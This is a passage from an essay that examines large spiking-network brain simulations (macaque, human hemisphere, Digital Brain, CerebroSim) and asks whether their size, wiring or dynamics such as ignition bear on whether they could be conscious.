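
The Jülich group did much of its work on larger models within the Human Brain Project, a European research programme that ran from 2013 to 2023. In *A multi-scale layer-resolved spiking network model of resting-state dynamics*, Schmidt, Bakker and colleagues (2018) connected 32 microcircuits, one for each vision-related area of macaque cortex. Each area is represented by a patch of one square millimetre, whatever its real size. According to later work with the model, it has 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses. That is about 0.3% of the roughly 1.4 billion neurons in macaque cortex.

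The team scaled the microcircuit's local wiring to fit each area's thickness and cell density. The patch of primary visual cortex, V1, has 197,936 neurons, and the patch of TH, an area near the hippocampus, has 73,251. Where nobody had measured an area's cell density, the team estimated it from areas with similar layers. They assumed the same number of synapses per cubic millimetre everywhere, so a neuron receives more synapses where cells are sparse, from about 3,950 in V1 to 14,000 in TH, with an average of 9,500.

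The modelers based the wiring between areas on CoCoMac, a database of tracer studies in macaques, and a more recent set of tracer measurements. They included every connection between two areas that appeared in either source. They set its strength from the measurements where these existed, and otherwise from a rule that connections weaken exponentially with distance. The strongest connections have about a million times as many synapses as the weakest. Finally, they adjusted the wiring mathematically, because some versions of the network would otherwise have fallen silent or fired at their maximum rate.

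The model represents the rest of the brain, and the rest of each area, as random spikes, which make up about 35% of the inputs to each neuron. A neuron rests at −65 millivolts and fires at −50, and a single excitatory spike raises its voltage by about 0.15 millivolts, a hundredth of the way. An average neuron has some 3,300 synapses for random input, and each receives 10 spikes per second, so the neuron receives about 33 per millisecond. One can calculate from the model's parameters that these spikes supply an average current of about 1.45 nanoamperes. Through the neuron's resistance of 40 megaohms, this current alone would hold the voltage 58 millivolts above rest, almost four times the distance to the threshold. The cell doesn't fire constantly, because inhibitory synapses are 11 times stronger than excitatory ones, and the neighbouring inhibitory cells cancel most of the excitation. The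 voltage hovers below the threshold, and the cell fires when random fluctuations briefly raise the voltage enough.

Although the 32 areas belong to the visual system, the model has no eyes, and its only input is noise. It also has no plasticity.

### The metastable state

Nobody knows how strong the synapses between areas are relative to those within an area. Schmidt and colleagues therefore multiplied the strength of the long-range synapses by a factor, χ, which they varied between 1 and 2.5. At χ = 1 the network stays in a state of low, irregular firing. When they raised χ, they had to strengthen the connections onto inhibitory neurons by a further factor of two to balance the extra excitation.

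With these settings the network can enter a regime called metastable, just below the point at which it would tip into permanently high activity. Firing stays low for a while, then whole populations fire in a burst that dies down by itself. The spiking statistics match recordings from macaque V1 in this regime but differ considerably outside it. At intermediate values of χ, the pattern of which areas become active together also resembles the pattern in brain scans of resting monkeys. The bursts travel mainly in the feedback direction, from higher visual areas to lower ones, as activity does in visual imagery and sleep.

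Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, describe this state as "reflecting resting-state activity in lightly anesthetized monkeys". The resemblance is between statistics, such as how often cells fire and how closely the activity of different areas rises and falls together. It does not imply that the model is drowsy as a monkey would be. The model contains no anaesthetic, no receptors for one to act on and no arousal system for it to suppress.

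Matching such statistics is also a fairly weak test. The microcircuit results suggest that many networks with different detailed wiring would produce similar averages, and Schmidt and colleagues chose χ partly because it gave a good match. Taken at face value, the comparison would suggest a state in which a monkey's awareness is reduced or perhaps absent.

Golosio and colleagues ran the model on 32 graphics processors, and each simulated second took about 15 seconds to compute. Their program builds the network in under a minute. It draws the connections at random, so a new starting number for the random number generator gives different connections with the same statistics. The team used ten different starting numbers for their timing tests, so no single simulated macaque persists from one run to the next.

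### One hemisphere of human cortex

Pronold, van Meegen and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex*, applied the same method to all 34 areas of one human hemisphere in a standard brain atlas. These include frontal areas, the insula and the anterior cingulate, which many researchers connect with emotion and the unpleasantness of pain. The model again represents one square millimetre of each area, with 3.47 million neurons and 42.8 billion synapses in total. Each neuron has about 12,300 synapses on average, but the model has only about 0.02% as many neurons as the 16 billion in human cortex. Each area has only generic point neurons and random wiring within populations, so the label "insula" identifies the measurements the modellers used for that patch but is no evidence that the patch does what a human insula does.

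The method depends on tracing axons, which involves injecting living animals and so is not possible in people. Pronold and colleagues therefore had to combine several substitutes. They took neuron densities and layer thicknesses from a classic anatomical atlas by von Economo and Koskinas, and the ratio of excitatory to inhibitory cells from an electron-microscope reconstruction of a piece of human temporal lobe. They set the connections between areas using diffusion imaging, a type of brain scan that follows the movement of water along bundles of axons. These scans show roughly how strongly two areas are linked, but not individual synapses.

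Even the share of long-range connections is an extrapolation. In macaques, tracer data suggest that 21% of cortical neurons send axons into the white matter, the tissue beneath the cortex through which long connections run. Pronold and colleagues assumed that this share shrinks as the number of cortical neurons N grows, in proportion to 1/N^0.16. For a human cortex with 16 billion neurons, compared with the macaque's 1.4 billion, this gives:

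0.21 × (1.4/16)^0.16 ≈ 0.14

They then assumed that 14% of synapses are long-range too. They based the wiring inside each patch on the Potjans-Diesmann microcircuit. They gave the neurons no positions within their layer, so any two neurons of the same population in the same area are interchangeable. Because the program chooses partners at random, a neuron can connect to itself.

When the long-range synapses were as strong as the local ones, the areas barely influenced each other. The team therefore strengthened the long-range synapses and compared the results with electrical recordings from people and with brain scans of people at rest. The best-fitting version reproduces some aspects of both. The team also added a single extra spike to the network and followed how the disturbance spread, which would be very difficult to do in a living person. As in the macaque model, random input represents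 everything outside the patches.

| | Mouse cortex | Microcircuit | Macaque visual areas | Human hemisphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 9 million, biophysical | 77,169, point | 4.13 million, point | 3.47 million, point |
| Synapses | 26 billion | 300 million | 24.2 billion | 42.8 billion |
| Simulated synapses per neuron | 2,900 | 3,900 | 5,900 | 12,300 |
| Coverage | nearly all cortical neurons | one square millimetre | 0.3% of cortical neurons | 0.02% of cortical neurons |
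| Input from outside | constant current (public version) | random spikes or constant current | random spikes | random spikes |
| Source of wiring between areas | tracers in mice | none | tracers in macaques, distance rule | diffusion scans of people |

The macaque figure of 5,900 is lower than the average of 9,500 given earlier because it leaves out the synapses that receive random spikes.

### Whose wiring is it?

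Like the mouse model, the macaque and human models do not have the wiring of any individual. The macaque model combines tracer data from many monkeys with local wiring and a ratio of excitatory to inhibitory cells that both come from cat visual cortex. The human model combines data from people who lived generations apart and uses the same microcircuit as the macaque model for its local connections.

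This does not rule out feeling, but it weakens one argument for concern, which is that mice can suffer and the model is a mouse cortex running on a computer. In a living mouse, development and experience have shaped the connections so that particular cells respond to particular things, such as an approaching shadow. A network that only matches the average number of connections between cell types may have none of this structure, and the announcement of the mouse run contains no evidence that the simulation has it.

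To do better, modellers would need a connectome, a map of every synapse in a brain. The closest thing for mammalian cortex is the MICrONS cube, whose results were published in 2025. According to the Allen Institute, scientists at Baylor College of Medicine and Stanford University first recorded about 75,000 neurons in a live mouse as it ran on a treadmill and viewed images. Other teams then sliced and imaged the same tissue and used artificial intelligence to trace about 5.4 kilometres of its wiring. The result links what many cells responded to with the connections they had in that one mouse.

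Each cube holds 84,000 to 120,000 neurons, so a mouse cortex of 10 million neurons would take about 80 to 120 cubes. Only one exists so far, and most of its neurons have not been fully checked for tracing errors. Electron microscopes show where a synapse is and how large it is, and researchers can estimate its strength from its size. But even a complete map made this way would not show how each cell's ion channels behave or which neuromodulators had been acting on it.

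## Is a simulation with as many neurons as a human brain a simulation of a human brain?

None of the models described so far has more than about nine million neurons. Other teams have run far larger networks, two of them with 86 billion neurons, a common estimate for the human brain. The way their builders reach such numbers suggests that neuron count is a poor guide to moral standing. If it were a good guide, these networks would deserve more concern than any other simulation.

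### The cat-scale dispute

In November 2009 IBM announced that a team led by Dharmendra Modha had simulated a network on the scale of a cat's cortex, using 147,456 processors at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Modha (2009) gave the size on his blog as 1.62 billion neurons and 8.61 trillion synapses. The model used point neurons wired according to statistics from cat cortex, and it included a thalamus. Unlike most of the models described so far, it also had lasting plasticity. At its fastest it ran 83 times slower than real time.

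In one demonstration, the team fed the network a pattern shaped like the IBM logo and watched activity travel through the layers and areas like a wave. Modha said the wave looked remarkably like those researchers record in living cortex, but added that the network was not learning the logo. In other runs, the network alternated between active and quiet periods, as a brain does in sleep or quiet waking.

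Henry Markram, the director of the Blue Brain Project, responded with an angry letter to IBM's chief technology officer and sent copies to reporters. He called the work a "scam" and a "hoax", according to eWeek's *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam*. He objected that IBM had simulated neurons as points, with no branches or detailed ion channels. He wrote that anyone with a big enough computer could simulate a billion points, and that his own group had run tens of millions of them years earlier as a benchmark. He thought it unethical to call the result a simulation of a cat's brain.

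Modha had not quite claimed to have simulated a cat brain. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) reports that he corrected every journalist who interviewed him, insisting on "cat-scale" instead of "cat brain". He also wrote on his blog that the cat-scale simulation "does not chase the rat". The work won the Gordon Bell Prize, which rewards achievements in high-performance computing, and as computing it was impressive. But a phrase like "cat-scale" can easily be read in the way that Markram objected to.

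Markram's remedy was more detailed neurons. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, an excerpt from a book by the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, argues that Markram's complaint also applies to his own project, Blue Brain. Seung argues that anyone can solve a huge number of equations and call the result a brain, and that Blue Brain had no clear criterion of success either. He credits Markram with realistic neurons but thinks Blue Brain's wiring was largely guesswork. A brain has far fewer types of neuron than neurons, so once modellers have a good model of each type, they mostly still need to specify which neurons connect to which.

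Biologists have the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, but they lack good models of its roughly 300 neurons, almost every one of which is its own type. A convincing simulation needs both, and in 2009 IBM had neither for a cat's brain. The networks that now match the human brain in size use the same kind of simple neuron as IBM did, and most of their wiring is still random.

### The Digital Brain

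*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes a network of 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, which a team based mainly at Fudan University in Shanghai ran on 14,012 graphics processors. The team started from MRI scans of one of the paper's authors, which divided the brain into about 23,900 small volumes called voxels. The team gave each voxel neurons in proportion to its grey matter, the tissue that contains the cell bodies.

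The strength of the links between voxels comes from diffusion scans, and only 0.72% of the possible pairs are linked. An average cortical voxel contains more than 800,000 neurons, which connect to each other within the voxel according to a generic plan of the cortical layers based on studies of cat visual cortex.

The model's 86 billion neurons are less impressive than they sound, because 69 billion of them are in the cerebellum, which a normal mind does not seem to need. Neurons in the model's cerebellum receive an average of 100 inputs and those elsewhere an average of 1,000, whereas real neurons, as the team acknowledges, can have 10,000. These averages give about 24 trillion connections, half the published total. The team may be counting each connection twice, once for each of the two receptor types it acts through.

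The Digital Brain took between 65 and 119 seconds to compute each simulated second, depending on how often its neurons fired. Modha had predicted in 2009 that human-scale simulations would run at close to real time by 2019. The Digital Brain also leaves out signal delays between neurons and learning at synapses.

Lu and colleagues compared the network with functional MRI (fMRI) of the same person at rest. fMRI tracks the oxygen in the blood as a rough sign of neural activity. Their program simulated a short stretch of activity, calculated the fMRI signal it would produce, and compared this with the measured signal. It then adjusted the synapse strengths in each voxel and went on to the next stretch. The simulated and measured signals matched closely, with an average correlation of 0.93. However, this mainly shows that the adjustments worked, because the program kept correcting the network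 towards the measured signal.

The team did this fitting on a smaller network, with 200 million neurons and 100 synapses per neuron. They then built larger versions with the same statistics and found that these produced highly consistent fMRI signals. Since a network with 1/430 of the neurons also matches the fMRI data, the match can't be used to determine what the other 85.8 billion neurons contribute.

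In a harder test, the same author lay in the scanner for 30 trials, looking at pictures and rating how pleasant each one felt. The team inferred from his scans what input his primary visual cortex must have received, and injected that input into the same area of the network. They kept the resting-state settings for all other regions. The simulation's correlation with his real fMRI signal was above 0.98 in the visual area, where the team had fitted the input, but averaged only 0.53 over the whole brain. It was lowest in the deep structures below the cortex (0.37) and in the brainstem (0.35). Some theories that Birch takes seriously locate the basis of feeling in this part of the brain.

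Lu and colleagues also used the simulated activity to predict the man's ratings, and the predictions correlated with his real ratings at 0.58. This does not suggest that the network found anything pleasant. The input came from his visual cortex, and the team had used his brain scans to train the formula that turned activity into ratings. A network that passed his visual signal along roughly the right paths could produce the same result. The team found that regions with more connections to the visual input area matched better, which fits this explanation.

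### A test network for JUPITER

The Jülich group aims to simulate only the human cortex. Golosio and colleagues calculate that JUPITER, the group's new supercomputer, could simulate 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses and store every synapse individually.

The calculation is an extrapolation. The largest network the researchers ran had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, on 1,024 graphics processors of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer whose operator limits larger jobs. To estimate what bigger networks would need, they had four processors each build a share of a larger network as if thousands of others were building the rest. They measured the memory and time this took, but no neurons fired in these trials.

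The test network is a random balanced network, not a model of cortex. It has one excitatory and one inhibitory population, and inhibition cancels most of the excitation. Each neuron receives 11,250 connections from neurons chosen at random across the whole network, possibly including itself. The network has no layers, areas or distances between neurons. Computer scientists use such networks because they are easy to enlarge and put a heavy load on the machine. Golosio and colleagues point out that real cortical neurons mostly connect to their neighbours, and that only a limited fraction project to remote areas.

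Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, writes that the scientists demonstrated a network with as many neurons as a human brain on JUPITER, but their paper only projects it. The 2026 paper on CerebroSim, the next network to reach 86 billion neurons, surveys the largest simulations and lists the Digital Brain and the mouse cortex on Fugaku but no full run on JUPITER.

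### CerebroSim

CerebroSim is a program by a team at Sun Yat-sen University in China. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *CerebroSim* that the program simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, using 11.2 million processor cores.

The model starts from MRI scans, as the Digital Brain does. The team divided the brain into 19,968 voxels, of which 18,432 are in the cortex and share about 16 billion neurons. The other 1,536 cover the rest of the brain, including the cerebellum, and share about 70 billion. A cortical voxel therefore has nearly 900,000 neurons on average, and a voxel elsewhere has about 46 million. There were as many cortical voxels as computing nodes in the run, which suggests that the team divided the cortex to suit the machine rather than the anatomy.

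Every neuron follows the same leaky integrate-and-fire rule. A diffusion scan provides a matrix that sets, for each pair of voxels, how likely neurons in one are to connect to neurons in the other. The program draws each synapse's strength and delay at random from a bell curve. Both stay fixed during the run because the team thinks too little is known about plasticity to set its parameters across a whole brain. Each neuron also receives its own stream of random spikes as background activity.

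Storing 100 trillion synapses takes an enormous amount of memory, so the team developed a way to generate them as needed. When a neuron fires, the program combines the neuron's identification number with a few other values to make a seed, the starting number for a random number generator. The generator then produces the targets, strengths and delays of that neuron's synapses. The same seed always gives the same numbers, so the neuron has the same synapses every time it fires, although they are not stored between spikes. In a test on 144 nodes with 0.78% of the brain's regions, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 21.8% of the original. Feng and colleagues do not say whether the full run used this method.

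In 2005 the mathematician Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network of 100 billion neurons and a quadrillion synapses, ten times as many synapses as CerebroSim has, by recomputing the synapses as needed instead of storing them. This method works only if learning never changes the synapses, because the program would have to store the changes.

Feng and colleagues plot when 5,638 neurons fired in a "normal" network and in an "epilepsy" network. These neurons come from four voxels in the cortical area for touch and make up about one in 15 million of the simulated neurons. The team describes the normal network's activity as stable and the epilepsy network's as more irregular and clustered, but does not compare either with recordings from a person. In their conclusion, they acknowledge an "apparent mismatch" between the output of such simulations and fMRI signals. They hope that better models of how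 neural activity affects blood flow will resolve it.

They also do not say how much brain time the run simulated. The main phase took about 48 minutes of computing, which could correspond to a minute of brain activity or a few seconds.

### How much of the wiring comes from a brain?

The CerebroSim matrix is the model's main source of information about which parts of the brain connect to which. Its size is easy to work out:

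19,968 × 19,968 ≈ 399 million entries

100 trillion synapses ÷ 399 million entries ≈ 250,000 synapses per entry

On average, then, one number from a brain scan stands for a quarter of a million synapses. The scan influences how many synapses run between two voxels, but a random number generator determines which cells they join. Because most pairs of voxels have no link, each entry above zero stands for more synapses than this average suggests. If the matrix is as sparse as the Digital Brain's, fewer than three million entries are above zero, and each would stand for tens of millions of synapses on average.

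A list of the targets of a human brain's 100 trillion synapses would fill about 460 terabytes, since identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits. The matrix, at four bytes per entry, fills 1.6 gigabytes. It therefore leaves out almost everything that would distinguish a real brain's wiring from that of any other network with the same averages. The same is true of smaller models such as the microcircuit, which also has random connections.

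The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, which is less than the matrix, yet it is enough to produce a baby that can feel pain. This is possible because the genome directs a process of growth rather than listing average connection strengths. Cells find partners by chemical signals, and activity then strengthens some synapses and removes others. As Seung notes, this removal makes the surviving connections non-random. CerebroSim has no growth or learning, so its wiring stays as the random number generator made it.

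A second objection is that consciousness may not depend on individual connections. Some theories emphasise the large-scale exchange of signals between areas, and a scan does capture part of that pattern. The wiring argument cannot settle whether these theories are right, but a human-scale network of this kind still lacks whatever depends on specific connections, such as a memory, a skill or the ability to recognise a face. Swapping the connections of two neurons of the same kind in the same voxel would change nothing that the model's builders check. So even the Digital Brain, which was built from one man's scans, is not a copy of his mind.

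### The simulations compared

The first table lists the simulations in order of size, with dashes for missing figures. A real-time factor below 1 means that the simulation runs faster than the brain. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) reports the record for the microcircuit, 22.7 times the speed of real tissue.

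| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcircuit | 77,000 | 300 million | point | 0.044 |
| Human hemisphere | 3.47 million | 42.8 billion | point | – |
| Macaque visual areas | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | point | about 15 |
| Rat touch cortex (Blue Brain) | 4.2 million | 13.2 billion | biophysical | about 860 in one Blue Brain run |
| Mouse cortex (Fugaku) | 9 million | 26 billion | biophysical, passive dendrites | up to 32 |
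| Jülich random network, largest run | 230 million | 2.59 trillion | point | – |
| IBM cat-scale | 1.62 billion | 8.61 trillion | point | 83 to 1,000 |
| Digital Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | point | 65 to 119 |
| CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | point | not stated |

The second table leaves out the Jülich random network, which nobody intends as a model of a brain.

| Simulation | Source of wiring | Lasting plasticity | Input | Output checked against |
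|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcircuit | a dozen studies, mainly of rats and cats | no | random spikes or constant current | typical firing in living cortex |
| Human hemisphere | diffusion scans, tissue studies, microcircuit | no | random spikes | electrical recordings and scans of people at rest |
| Macaque visual areas | tracers in macaques, distance rule, microcircuit | no | random spikes | recordings from visual cortex, scans of resting monkeys |
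| Rat touch cortex | contacts between reconstructed cells, pruned by rule | no, in standard runs | random conductance, recorded thalamic spike times | five rodent experiments |
| Mouse cortex | tracers in mice, rules for cell types | no | constant current (public version) | no comparison reported |
| IBM cat-scale | statistics from cat cortex | yes | test patterns such as a logo | general resemblance to cortical waves and rhythms |
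| Digital Brain | one person's MRI, layer plan from cats | no | random noise, visual signal inferred from fMRI | the same person's fMRI and picture ratings |
| CerebroSim | MRI and diffusion scans | no | random spikes | no comparison reported |

The checks are not stricter for larger networks. The rat model has about 1/20,000 as many neurons as CerebroSim, but it has undergone the most specific tests, including comparisons with experiments that its builders had not used to tune it. Greater size does not bring learning either, since the only network in the table with lasting plasticity in its standard form dates from 2009.

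### Could size matter anyway?

Markus Diesmann, who leads the Jülich work, told New Scientist that large networks "can do qualitatively different things than small ones", as Tangermann reports. This view has some support. Modellers of the microcircuit found that removing synapses to save computing time changes how a network behaves, and a full-size network avoids this distortion. Some kinds of activity may also need many areas and long distances to develop.

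Thomas Nowotny, a physicist at the University of Sussex, told the same magazine that researchers may manage simulations as large as a brain but cannot make "simulations of the brain". The two remarks are compatible, because Diesmann's concerns what large networks can do and Nowotny's concerns what they represent. A large network could turn out to do something interesting without being a brain, and this would bear on its moral standing if credible theories connect the new ability with feeling.

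The number of neurons alone is weak evidence for or against welfare. An adult fruit fly is a sentience candidate by Birch's standard, though its whole brain has 54.5 million synapses and CerebroSim has almost two million times as many. But the fly's nervous system was shaped by evolution and development, is connected to a body, and can learn what to seek and avoid.

Diesmann's claim could at least be tested by running the same model at several sizes and looking for abilities that appear only in the largest. The Digital Brain team ran its network at different sizes and reported that the fMRI signals were highly consistent. This coarse measure could easily miss a change in what the neurons do together, but so far it shows no sign that something new appears at 86 billion neurons.

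## Do the simulations have the functional features that theories of consciousness look for?

The number of neurons is a poor guide to consciousness, so it makes more sense to examine what the neurons do together. If functionalism is right, a program with the right organisation can be conscious. Scientific theories of consciousness offer some idea of what that organisation might be, since most of them describe brain processes that a program could in principle carry out.

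### A checklist written for AI

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) derives 14 "indicator properties" from leading theories of consciousness. Its nineteen authors include neuroscientists, philosophers and AI researchers, Birch among them. They adopt functionalism as a working hypothesis and use only theories compatible with it, so they leave out integrated information theory, which makes consciousness depend on a system's physical make-up. They don't endorse any single theory, but argue that a system with more of the indicators is more likely to be conscious.

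| Theory | What a system needs |
|---|---|
| Recurrent processing | loops in the processing of input; organised perception of a whole scene |
| Global workspace | specialised modules that work in parallel; a workspace of limited capacity, with selection of what enters it; broadcast from the workspace to all modules; attention that depends on the system's current state |
| Higher-order theories | perception that noise or the system itself can also set off; monitoring that separates reliable perception from noise; beliefs and actions that follow this monitoring; sparse and smooth coding of qualities such as colour |
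| Attention schema | a predictive model of the system's own attention, which helps to control it |
| Predictive processing | perception that works by predicting its input |
| Agency and embodiment | learning from feedback in order to pursue goals; a model of how the system's outputs change its inputs |

The method yields a degree of confidence that a system is conscious. Suppose someone thinks functionalism has a 50% chance of being true, global workspace theory has a 20% chance if functionalism is true, and a certain network has a 10% chance of meeting the theory's conditions. On this theory alone, the network has a 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1%, chance of being conscious. Other theories can add to that figure. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), which updates the method, also uses the indicators to adjust confidence that a particular system is conscious.

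Butlin and colleagues examine a system's internal workings because its behaviour can mislead. A chatbot trained on human writing can talk about feelings while working quite unlike a brain. The method also suits simulated cortex, which mostly has no behaviour to judge.

But Butlin and colleagues wrote the list for AI systems, so applying it to brain simulations is an inference. AI systems usually perform a task, which makes it fairly easy to see how they process their inputs. A simulation copies the brain's anatomy, sometimes without any of the functions that the anatomy performs. The theories are also vague about how closely a system must resemble a human brain. Butlin and colleagues acknowledge that, on a loose reading, surprisingly simple systems can meet the theories' conditions.

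### Loops are almost everywhere

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory is mainly about vision. When light reaches the eye, signals first sweep through the visual areas from lower to higher. This sweep can pick out features such as edges, but Lamme thinks it happens without experience. In his view, experience arises when higher areas send signals back to lower ones and the exchange produces an organised scene, in which objects stand out from their background.

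All the large simulations have loops. The macaque model has both forward and feedback connections between visual areas, as the theory requires. The Blue Brain model has loops within a single area. But the random network that the Jülich group used to test supercomputers also has loops, since a neuron's spikes soon affect its own input through many routes.

Butlin and colleagues call recurrence a weak condition because many AI systems already meet it. They still consider it important because systems without it are much worse candidates for consciousness. But a feature can't help distinguish between candidates if nearly all of them have it.

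A stricter version of the condition would not help much either. Butlin and colleagues distinguish algorithmic recurrence, in which a program applies the same operations repeatedly, from implementational recurrence, in which the same physical components process a signal repeatedly. A network without loops can have algorithmic recurrence if it has enough layers that repeat each other. Some critics think Lamme's theory requires implementational recurrence, though Lamme told Butlin and colleagues that the weaker reading is possible. Large brain simulations normally keep each neuron's state on one processor, which exchanges spikes with the others. They may therefore be somewhat closer to implementational recurrence than most AI systems are, but the same is true of the random test network.

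Organised perception is a much harder test, and there is no evidence that any of the large simulations passes it. The macaque model has 32 vision-related areas but receives no image to organise. The Blue Brain team gave its network realistic touch signals and measured the size and timing of the responses, not whether the network represented an object pressing on the skin. The Digital Brain received a visual signal inferred from a man's brain scans, but the comparison with his scans can't show whether the network separated objects in the picture from their background.

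Even a simulation that satisfied Lamme's theory might not be conscious. The theory explains which visual processes are conscious in a person who is already awake, and it may assume other conditions that people normally meet. Butlin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ned Block's doubt that activity in visual areas would be conscious if the tissue were kept alive on its own.

### What could a resting network broadcast?

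Global workspace theory starts from the observation that specialised systems do much of the brain's work unconsciously and in parallel. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of these systems. Someone who consciously hears a kettle whistle can turn towards it, remember it, mention it or decide to ignore it. The workspace can hold only a little at a time, so information competes for entry.

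The models with many areas have some of the necessary anatomy. Signals can travel between distant regions, and in the human-hemisphere model the disturbance from one extra spike spreads through the network. But that model's areas aren't specialised systems in the theory's sense. Though they differ in size, cell density and connections, none does a job such as recognising faces or planning movements. There is also no sign of a mechanism that selects some information to distribute more widely and holds back the rest.

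A broadcast also needs content, meaning some difference in the sending area that the receiving areas could use, such as whether a kettle is whistling. In the macaque and human models, each neuron receives its own random spikes, independent of the other neurons' input. The average of this input across 100,000 neurons fluctuates only about a three-hundredth as much as the input to one neuron, because fluctuations in an average of independent inputs shrink with the square root of their number. The noise therefore gives an area almost nothing to pass on except a general level of activity. The wiring inside each population is random too, so there is no reason to expect different groups of cells to represent different things, such as a kettle and a bell.

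But lack of input does not rule out these features. A person lying in a dark, silent room still thinks, and a network could in principle generate its own content from noise. A much smaller simulation shows what that would require.

### Simulations built to ignite

When a faint stimulus is just strong enough for people to notice, activity in their frontal and parietal cortex either dies away or suddenly jumps to a high level that lasts a few hundred milliseconds. Workspace theorists call this jump ignition and regard it as the sign that information has entered the workspace.

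The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux helped develop the neural version of the theory. In 2003, they and a colleague published a simulation of ignition, which they used to explain why people often miss the second of two pictures shown in quick succession. *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness* (Dehaene and Changeux, 2005) extended that simulation. Its network has four areas, arranged from low to high, and each area has two columns, one for each of two stimuli. Each column has 120 neurons, for a total of 960. Fast connections carry signals up to the next area, and slower ones carry them back down, most strongly between columns that stand for the same stimulus. Columns for different stimuli inhibit each other. A single adjustable current into all the neurons represents the brain's arousal systems.

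A very brief stimulus sent one pulse of activity up through the areas. A slightly longer one made the higher areas send back enough excitation to sustain the activity that had set them off, and the matching columns in all four areas then fired together for 200 to 300 milliseconds. This ignition was easier to trigger when arousal was higher. At a high setting, a 5-millisecond stimulus could be enough. At lower settings the stimulus had to last 15 milliseconds, then more than 30, and below that even strong stimuli failed. Ignition disappeared when the researchers switched off the downward connections. They also presented the same 15-millisecond stimulus 100 times, and whether the network ignited depended on what its neurons were doing at the time.

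Sometimes the network ignited without a stimulus, with activity starting in the highest area and spreading downwards. At high arousal, it moved continuously from one ignited state to another. While the columns for stimulus 1 were spontaneously active, presenting stimulus 2 could not ignite its columns. Dehaene and Changeux compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people absorbed in a task fail to notice something obvious.

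So a network running on its own activity can have something to broadcast, at least in a minimal sense. But the designers built that content in by deciding which columns stood for which stimulus and wiring them to support each other. The macaque model's bursts resemble ignition in that they arise by themselves and mostly travel downwards, but they involve whole populations of neurons at once. Dehaene and Changeux stress that ignition is selective, with one group of neurons active and its rivals suppressed. The Blue Brain model's "all or nothing" bursts resemble ignition even less, since they can sweep through the entire network.

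### Does ignition amount to conscious access?

In *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access*, Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues (2025) simulated ignition in a model of 40 areas of macaque cortex, with the connections between areas taken from tracer studies. Each area has two excitatory populations and one inhibitory population, which the model describes by averages rather than as individual neurons. The team injected a weak current into the primary visual area for 50 milliseconds to mimic a brief, faint visual stimulus.

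The visual area responded in proportion to the strength of the stimulus and then went quiet. In some trials activity also spread to the prefrontal and parietal areas, where it settled at around 40 spikes per second, while in others it fell back to its starting level. Stronger stimuli produced this sustained activity more often, and the proportion of trials in which it occurred rose along the same S-shaped curve that researchers find in monkeys and people. The team had tuned the model so that one prefrontal area could stay in either a high or a low state, but about 17 areas behaved this way because of how they were connected.

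The researchers explain the behaviour with a simpler network of one excitatory and one inhibitory population. A single equation is enough to show the idea:

dS/dt = −k · S · (S − 0.2) · (S − 0.5) + I(t)

Here S is the level of excitation, t is time, I(t) is the stimulus, and k sets the speed. The values 0.2 and 0.5 are roughly those of the researchers' network, whose full equations are more complicated. Without a stimulus, S can rest at 0 or at 0.5. It falls to 0 from any value below 0.2 and settles at 0.5 from any value above 0.2. A brief stimulus raises S, and if S is above 0.2 when the stimulus ends, the network ignites. In the full model, random noise determines whether the network ignites when S is close to 0.2.

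An equation with one variable reproduces the abrupt, all-or-none jump of ignition, and nobody would call the equation conscious. The jump also appears easily in bigger models. *Cortical ignition dynamics is tightly linked to the core organisation* (Castro, El-Deredy and colleagues, 2020) reports that, in mean-field simulations of the resting human brain, a region's tendency to ignite depends on whether it belongs to a strongly interconnected core. *The cortical ignition is related to local and mesoscale features* (Castro and Orio, 2020) applies the same kind of analysis to the wiring of macaques, mice, rats and fruit flies.

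There is good evidence that ignition accompanies consciousness in people. Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021), in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, found the same split into high and low activity when people listened for faint sounds, even when they did not have to report what they heard. But a person's brain already has systems that can use the information. *The involvement of the human prefrontal cortex in the emergence of visual awareness*, a study of people who viewed barely visible patterns, distinguishes ignition, a sudden discharge of neurons, from conscious access, in which many systems share the content, so that someone who has consciously seen a striped pattern can describe or draw it.

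Nothing in the macaque simulation describes or draws the stimulus. The researchers counted a trial as a detection if activity in one prefrontal area stayed high. In a monkey, such activity comes before a movement that reports the stimulus and can guide memory and choice, but in the model it guides nothing and could convey only that something appeared. Klatzmann and colleagues do not claim to have built a conscious system. They note that the model does not address attention, metacognition (monitoring one's own mental states) or self-awareness, and that it leaves out everything below the cortex. They add that their mechanism could still explain the activity recorded in monkeys even if workspace theory is wrong.

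These models therefore have the signature of a workspace and part of its mechanism, but lack most of its function. Under workspace theory, they are still better candidates for consciousness than a network of 86 billion neurons that has never shown selective ignition, though that doesn't make them strong candidates.

### Monitoring, attention and prediction

Higher-order theories hold that a perception becomes conscious when the system in some way represents that perception to itself. According to one recent version, perceptual reality monitoring, a mechanism in the brain distinguishes sensory activity caused by the outside world from activity caused by imagination or random noise, and we are conscious of the perceptions it marks as reliable.

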